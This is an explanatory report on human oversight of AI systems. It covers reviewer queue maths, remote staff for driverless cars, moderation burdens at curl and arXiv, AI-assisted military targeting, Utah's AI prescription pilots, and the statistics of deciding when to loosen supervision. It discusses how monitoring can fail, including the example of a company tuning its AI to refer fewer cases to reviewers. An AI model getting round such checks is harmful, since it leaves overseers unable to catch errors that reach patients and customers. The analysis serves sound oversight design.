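average wait = review time × busy share / (1 − busy share)

For three-minute reviews, this gives:

| Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 min |
| 80% | 12 min |
| 90% | 27 min |
| 95% | 57 min |

The wait grows quickly because a reviewer who is nearly always busy has little spare time to clear a backlog. The model assumes that outputs arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times vary widely around an average of three minutes (following an exponential distribution), and that nothing leaves the queue unreviewed. It gives the long-run average wait. Waits would be half as long if every review took exactly three minutes, and longer if outputs arrived in bursts, as they would from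 agents that all start work at nine o'clock.

Drafts wait much less when reviewers share one queue. Suppose the insurer's drafts arrive evenly over an eight-hour day and seven reviewers are available throughout, so that each is busy 89% of the time. The average wait is 25 minutes if each reviewer has a separate pile. With one shared queue, it is just under three minutes, because no draft waits behind a slow one while another reviewer is free.

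Reviewers can also shorten the queue by reading faster, so a backlog threatens the quality of review. If a reviewer who is busy 95% of the time cuts each review from 3 minutes to 2.5, the average wait falls from 57 minutes to 9.5. A manager who tracks only waiting times would see this as a huge improvement.

The alternative to adding supervisors is to slow the machines down. Zoox, which runs driverless taxis, tracks how busy its remote staff are. If they are too busy, it can bring in more staff, move work to another centre or reduce the number of taxis available.

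### Remote staff for driverless cars

Driverless cars offer some of the few public figures on how many machines one person covers. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven operators about the staff who help their vehicles remotely. None would disclose how often those staff intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

At most of the companies, remote staff can advise a vehicle but can't drive it. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) explains that Aurora's driverless trucks request help with situations such as an unusual road closure. The truck follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, it is designed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

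The companies' letters, from February and March 2026, describe the following arrangements:

| Operator | What remote staff can do | Staff numbers disclosed | Working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | None | 12-hour shifts |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | "Relatively small number" | 7¾-hour shifts, with 10 minutes' break per 75 worked |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest another path | None | Not stated |
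| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | None | Not stated |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, and as a last resort drive at up to 10 mph | None | Typically 7½ hours of active work |
| Waymo | Advise, including suggesting a path | About 70 on duty worldwide | Typically 9-hour shifts |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | None | Not stated |

Waymo also has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but the company said in its letter that nobody had used it outside training.

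Waymo has more than 3,000 cars and about 70 remote workers on duty at a time, or about 43 cars per worker. We calculated this ratio ourselves because the company treats its own figure as confidential. Some cars are always parked, so each worker covers fewer than 43 moving cars. The 70 workers don't include the mechanics, cleaners and other local staff who support the fleet. Because Waymo operates day and night, keeping 70 people on duty takes about 294 employees if each works 40 hours a week.

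Waymo's remote staff have at most 1.8 minutes per ride on average, since seventy people on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours of work a week and Waymo gives about 400,000 paid rides a week. It is unknown how much of that time they spend helping cars. Waymo reports that a typical request takes seconds to answer, and that cars resolve most requests themselves before anyone answers.

The 43-to-1 ratio is possible because these workers respond to requests for help instead of watching the cars. They wait in a shared pool, and the system assigns each request to someone trained for it. A worker who had to notice the cars' mistakes without being alerted could cover far fewer cars. The ratio therefore measures how many cars one person can help, and it depends on the cars detecting when they need help.

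A remote worker can also introduce an error. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Each operator assured the senator that its vehicles would reject dangerous advice, but this case shows that the car's own check can fail, though not how often it does.

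About half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines. They need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one, which Markey's office regards as a safety risk. Waymo replies that it trains these workers on local road rules and leaves collisions and other complex events to a specialist team in the US. The median one-way delay between a car and the overseas centres is 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for the American centres. Because the workers don't steer the cars, this delay matters much less than it otherwise would.

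Better driving software can reduce the need for staff. At Motional, help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. These figures are shares, so they don't show how far the total number of requests fell. To judge whether staffing is adequate, a regulator would need three figures that the companies withhold: requests per mile, staff time per request, and how often staff give wrong advice.

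### The people who label data and moderate content

AI companies also depend on people who rate a model's answers, label examples for it to learn from and remove violent or sexual content before a product reaches its users. Many work for contractors, and their pay varies widely. In January 2023, *Time* reported that the outsourcing firm Sama had paid Kenyan workers about $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax to label disturbing text for OpenAI. In September 2025, *The Guardian* reported that the contractor GlobalLogic paid people in the US from $16 an hour to rate the answers of Google's AI.

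These figures are from different years, countries and jobs, so they don't show a trend in pay. The *Guardian* also reported that the time allowed for a task fell from 30 minutes to 15, though raters still had to read and fact-check about 500 words per answer.

Working conditions affect how well people check, as well as their welfare. Bainbridge's finding that people can watch effectively for only half an hour suggests that May Mobility's rule of a break every 75 minutes helps workers stay attentive. People who moderate violent material also need breaks from the material itself, but piece-rate pay or a strict timer discourages them from taking any.

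### Volunteers who receive the extra work

AI users can send AI output to people who never agreed to check it. Maintainers of open-source software, for example, have to read each bug report to find out whether the bug is real. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about a fifth of the security reports curl received that year were AI-generated junk. Only about 5% of all reports described a genuine vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours.

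Those figures imply that the team spent between 30 and 240 hours for each genuine vulnerability it found. The low end assumes three people spent half an hour each on 20 reports, and the high end assumes four people spent three hours each on the same number. Curl stopped paying rewards for such reports at the end of January 2026, which removed a motive for sending careless reports but also ended the reward for careful ones. As models improve, maintainers may receive more true reports, which also take work because someone has to reproduce each bug, fix it and test the fix.

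### The arXiv limit

ArXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, relies on volunteer moderators to keep out poor work. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or one for every 4.5 papers (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). On October 1, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a fairly small share of authors was taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time (Gault, 2026). Good papers could wait days or weeks as a result.

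Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Submissions had grown by nearly 3% a month on average over the previous two years, so the cap may have slowed growth slightly, but one month of data is too little to tell. The cap was meant to reduce the time moderators spend on bad papers, which the submission total doesn't measure.

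The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can get round it by taking turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do. The limit can also hold up honest researchers. Avasthi (2026) objects that it ties the pace of science to the hours moderators have available, when AI and automated laboratories let some people produce results much faster. Rejected papers count towards the limit too, so a researcher whose first two submissions are rejected has to wait until the next month.

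ArXiv had already stopped accepting direct submissions of review articles and position papers in computer science, and had begun requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. It had also threatened a one-year suspension for authors who submit unchecked AI output. CERN Courier (2026) gives invented references and leftover instructions from the model as examples of the evidence arXiv would need. The suspension rule puts responsibility for checking back on the author, who is usually best placed to do it, but it can catch only mistakes that leave clear traces.

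SocArXiv, a similar site for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), explains that it did this to ease the pressure on moderators and give itself time to write a policy. This surely reduced the number of papers to read, but it also excluded good ones because of their topic.

### The STOC 2027 rules

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicted between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. The organisers worried about the volume, and also about speakers who couldn't answer basic questions, because AI has made it easier to solve important problems without understanding them.

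They made five main changes:

- Each author can appear on no more than five submissions.
- Authors' names are visible to reviewers.
- Every submission is public.
- An author has to record a 20- to 30-minute video that explains the paper.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI, but they have to disclose it.

STOC's public list of submissions reached 1,665 papers, slightly above the predicted range and about double the usual number. Two related conferences with earlier figures, SODA and ITCS, had grown by 50% and 66%. The rules didn't keep STOC submissions at previous levels, though there might have been even more without them. A limit of five papers per person affects only the few people who would have submitted six or more.

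The programme committee has 99 members. If each paper needs three reviews and the committee writes them all, each member has to write about 50, compared with 24 for 800 papers. In practice, outside reviewers do some of the work. Public submissions make reviewing easier in one way, because reviewers can put a paper into an AI system without breaching confidentiality.

The videos mostly add work for authors. Watching all 1,665 would take 555 to 833 hours, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* don't require reviewers to watch them. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, and a paper without a video counts as withdrawn. The videos test whether an author understands the result, not whether the proof is correct, and an author who understands a paper well may still explain it badly.

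It is too early to judge whether the rules improved the papers or the reviews, since authors will learn the decisions on February 1, 2027. The organisers describe the rules as experiments. They could learn from them by comparing reviewers' ratings of papers before and after watching the video, and by checking whether the videos revealed problems that were not apparent from the papers.

### A thousand targets in a day

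The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 shows why the number of targets matters when an error can't be undone. *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

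Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. *Outlook India* reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

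A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that pace alone isn't enough to conclude that human review was inadequate. Many people can review targets at once, so each review can take longer than 86 seconds, and planners may have examined some targets long before the war. Half an hour of review by one analyst per target would take 500 hours in total. That would keep about 21 analysts on duty around the clock for a day, which a large military could easily provide.

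Amodei's statement doesn't show that it was adequate either. A person can make the final decision after examining the evidence for an hour or after glancing at a recommendation. To judge the review, an investigator would need to know how many people checked each target, how long they spent, how often they rejected one and whether they could see how old the intelligence was. If the record still described a school as a military site, even a careful reviewer who checked the target against that record would have found a match. More reviewers would have helped only if somebody had the time and authority to question the record, and a newer source to check it against.

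## Deciding when to loosen supervision

Supervision takes staff time, so organisations want to check less of an AI's work once it has a good record. Anthropic reduced checks on its coding agent when it made automatic approval the default, and Utah is trying the same with medical prescriptions. How much less to check depends on how much a good record proves and on what could make it out of date.

### Utah's acne pilot

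In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatment to adults. A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone, and the AI produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. Supervision loosens in three stages, as described in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026):

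| Stage | Patients | What physicians check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case after the AI has issued the prescription, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | All later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician | None stated |

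To reach the next stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve the move in writing. The AI must also catch every "hard stop" (a rule that excludes a patient from AI treatment), according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a different schedule, with one physician in the first stage and weekly samples in the third, but the state's account matches the table.

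The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe pills, including hormonal treatments and isotretinoin, a strong acne drug. It must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne, organ impairment or another reason to avoid the drugs. Patients can ask for a physician at any hour.

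These limits reduce the harm a mistake can do, no matter how few prescriptions a physician reads. The Utah office applies the same reasoning to every proposal, and is less willing to test a system when the harm from a wrong answer would be worse or harder to undo.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the physicians find nothing wrong with the first 100 prescriptions. The AI could still have a substantial error rate and have been lucky. If its true error rate is p, the chance of n correct cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that still gives a 5% chance of a clean record is approximately

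p = 3 / n

If a system handles n cases without an error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 cases without an error, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such cases.

The rule assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a share d, the limit rises to 3 / (n × d):

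| Cases with no error found | Reviewers catch all errors | They catch 60% | They catch 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.17% | 0.33% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.017% | 0.033% |

Utah's use of two physicians in the first stage helps. If each catches 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%, and the limit after 100 apparently clean cases falls from 5% to 3.6%. If they tend to miss the same errors, the limit stays closer to 5%. An organisation can estimate its own d by planting known errors and counting how many its reviewers catch.

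A record with one mistake is still useful, but the limit on the error rate is higher. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 with one error and 6.3 with two. An AI with two known errors in 1,000 cases could have an error rate as high as about 0.6%, or 1% if reviewers catch only 60% of errors.

Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. If all of those had been correct, the rule of three would put the error rate below 0.03%. But Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, so they could have disagreed with almost 4%.

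### What agreement with physicians measures

The 95% target is a loose test when it is measured on only 100 cases. An AI that meets it exactly, with five disagreements, could have a true disagreement rate from about 2% to 11%. An AI that physicians disagree with 7% of the time would pass 29% of the time, and if it had three attempts, each with 100 new cases, it would pass at least once 64% of the time. The numbers of cases and attempts therefore need to be fixed in advance.

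Disagreement doesn't always mean the AI is wrong, because physicians also disagree with one another. In a separate Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. According to *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the medical board, clinicians in early data from that pilot agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and most disagreements carried only mild risks.

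A physician's agreement doesn't prove that the AI is right either. Physicians who see a finished prescription may accept it for the same reasons that participants in earlier experiments accepted wrong diagnoses. Utah could get a more informative figure by having physicians choose a treatment from the patient's photos and answers before they see the AI's choice. This would take more of their time, but the first stage covers only 100 patients.

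### When a good record stops counting

**The harm from an error may be too large.** A clean record limits how often errors happen, but the organisation also has to consider what each one costs. Suppose checking one output costs c and an escaped error costs L. Checking prevents an average loss of p × d × L per output, so stopping makes financial sense only if that is less than c. After n cases in which reviewers found no errors, p × d could still be as high as 3 / n. The organisation therefore needs

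n > 3 × L / c

The insurer spends $2 to check each draft. If an escaped error costs $1,000, it needs 1,500 clean cases before it stops checking, and if an error costs $100,000, it needs 150,000. The detection rate drops out of the formula because two effects cancel: weaker reviewers make a clean record less reassuring, but the insurer also loses less when it stops using them. The cost of an escaped error, L, should include harm to customers, even if the insurer never has to pay for it.

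The same record could therefore justify sending small payments without human review while people still check large refusals. When harm can't be undone, it may be impossible to gather enough cases to justify less supervision, and it makes more sense to restrict what the AI can do, as Utah did with isotretinoin.

**The cases may change.** Doctronic's AI originally became eligible for lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total. Utah now requires 250 for each group of drugs. Under the old rule, 250 prescriptions without an error would have put the overall error rate below about 1.2%. But if only ten of them were from one group, that group's error rate could have been as high as 26%.

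Nolla's acne record would have the same weakness if the company expanded. Fadul hopes to treat patients as young as 13 and told KSL that the company is exploring birth control. Success with acne creams for adults would be little evidence that the AI can prescribe contraceptives safely.

**The model may change.** A new version may be more accurate on average and still fail on cases the old one handled well. The insurer can find some new mistakes with little effort by rerunning a few thousand old claims with known answers, but this won't test kinds of claim that are missing from the old files. The insurer also needs its supplier to announce updates, or it may unknowingly judge the new model by the old one's record.

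Performance can also get worse without an update, a problem that Gaube and colleagues call model drift and list among the risks of AI. For example, the insurer might issue a new policy with different exclusions, or customers might start sending photos instead of scanned forms.

### When to tighten supervision again

Before an organisation loosens supervision, it should decide what would make it tighten supervision again, while nobody yet depends on the savings. In Utah's acne pilot, a severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach must be reported to the regulators within 24 hours. The AI can then no longer prescribe on its own, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription.

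Most problems develop more gradually. The insurer could watch for these signs:

- Reviewers find more errors than usual in the random sample.
- A single error does serious harm, even though the error rate is low.
- The supplier changes the model, or the insurer starts using it for a new kind of claim.
- Appeals and complaints increase.
- The AI refers far more or far fewer cases to people. An increase may mean that the cases have become harder, and a decrease that the AI no longer recognises the hard ones.
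- Reviewers catch fewer seeded errors or approve drafts much faster than before.

A company can also manipulate referrals, since it can save money by having its AI refer fewer cases. The Utah office says it writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by doing this.

The insurer needs to decide how many errors in the random sample should trigger an investigation. With routing, its reviewers sample 1,000 confident drafts a month and normally catch about seven errors, though the number varies by chance. If the insurer investigates whenever reviewers catch 12 or more, it will have a false alarm about once every 19 months. If the error rate doubles, it has a 74% chance of noticing within the first month. Lowering the trigger to 10 raises that chance to 89% but causes a false alarm about every six months.

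A smaller sample can easily miss a problem. Suppose Nolla's AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month in the third stage, so physicians read 100 of them. If the error rate rises from 1% to 3% and the physicians catch 60% of errors, they have a 16% chance of finding no errors that month. The extra review of side effects gives them another way to notice the rise, but only after a patient has had a problem and reported it.

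Tightening supervision also requires enough reviewers. The insurer needs nine to read every draft. If it has kept only four, it will have to hold back most of its drafts or stop using the AI until it can hire and train more. The same applies to Nolla, because returning to full review takes far more physicians for 5,000 patients than for 100.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with safeguards that match each system's risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret, override and stop it, understand its limits, and stay aware of automation bias. The article doesn't set a number of error-free cases after which they can stop checking.

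Awareness may not achieve much by itself, since wrong advice lowered the scores of even the AI-trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial.

The most specific rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera against a list of suspects. An organisation can't act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Separate checks matter because a second person who knows that a colleague has confirmed the match may add little. EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users, on the grounds that two checks would be disproportionate.

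None of this applies yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

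Organisations will also need to know what counts as effective oversight. Johann Laux, who studies the law of human oversight, said on a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute that the technical standards were far behind. He worries that companies will treat oversight as a checklist. An employer could hand someone two sheets of paper about bias and errors, then tick a box to record the instruction. To find out whether the instructions work, it would have to test the person afterwards, which is slower and more expensive.

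The US state of Utah can waive its own rules for a pilot, but not federal rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's AI is a medical device that needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Utah office replies that its agreements don't affect the FDA's authority, which doesn't answer Gerke's question.

### Does human review make a flawed system look safe?

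In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, so the requirement can legitimise a flawed system without correcting it. An agency can answer critics by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, and avoid the question of whether it should use the system at all. Green proposed that agencies show evidence that the planned oversight works before using a system.

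Laux describes research showing that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is involved. This makes the concern more serious, because that trust is misplaced if the human catches few errors.

The dispute over Doctronic shows how easily review can be mistaken for evidence of safety. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the state to suspend the refill pilot. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), arguing that a physician still reviewed every refill, "ensuring the program is already operating safely at the standard of care". Review alone can't ensure that, because physicians may miss errors, but the state also required monthly reports, had disagreements analysed for risk and could cancel the pilot. It later arranged for outside experts to validate the company's data,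 which is closer to what Green wants.

Human review can also be unfair to the reviewer. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest person takes the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Laux gives the example of two Boeing crashes that people first blamed on the pilots, before they learned that an automated system had kept pushing the nose of the plane down.

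The insurer's reviewers are in a similar position, because they catch 60% of wrong decisions and so miss 16 a day even when they all do their jobs properly. If the insurer disciplines whoever approved a letter that later causes a scandal, it punishes that person for a failure rate it already knew about.

Utah's pilot could put physicians in this position too. In the third stage, no physician will have read most of the prescriptions, but each one still goes out under a physician's licence. The state does place some responsibility on the company, which must self-insure or carry insurance that covers the AI. The company also can't broadly disclaim liability for harm, and patients keep their right to sue.

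A good reply to Green is that having a person in charge serves purposes besides catching errors. Customers can appeal to that person, who can also be held to account for the outcome and has the power to stop the system. Ali Shah, who advises companies on AI at Accenture, said on the same podcast that having somebody accountable is central to what it means to rely on a business.

Appeals can also correct errors that reviewers miss. Suppose ten of the insurer's 16 escaped errors are wrongful refusals, and half of those customers appeal successfully. The insurer then corrects 29 of the AI's 40 errors instead of 24, the same number as if its reviewers had caught 72% of them. But some customers won't realise that a refusal was wrong, and few will appeal against an overpayment.

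The reply justifies putting someone in charge, but not assuming that this person will catch the errors. The manager who loosened supervision should answer for the errors that follow, rather than whoever happens to read the draft. The manager can change how the AI works and decide how many drafts go out unread, which a claims handler who reads 140 drafts a shift can't do.
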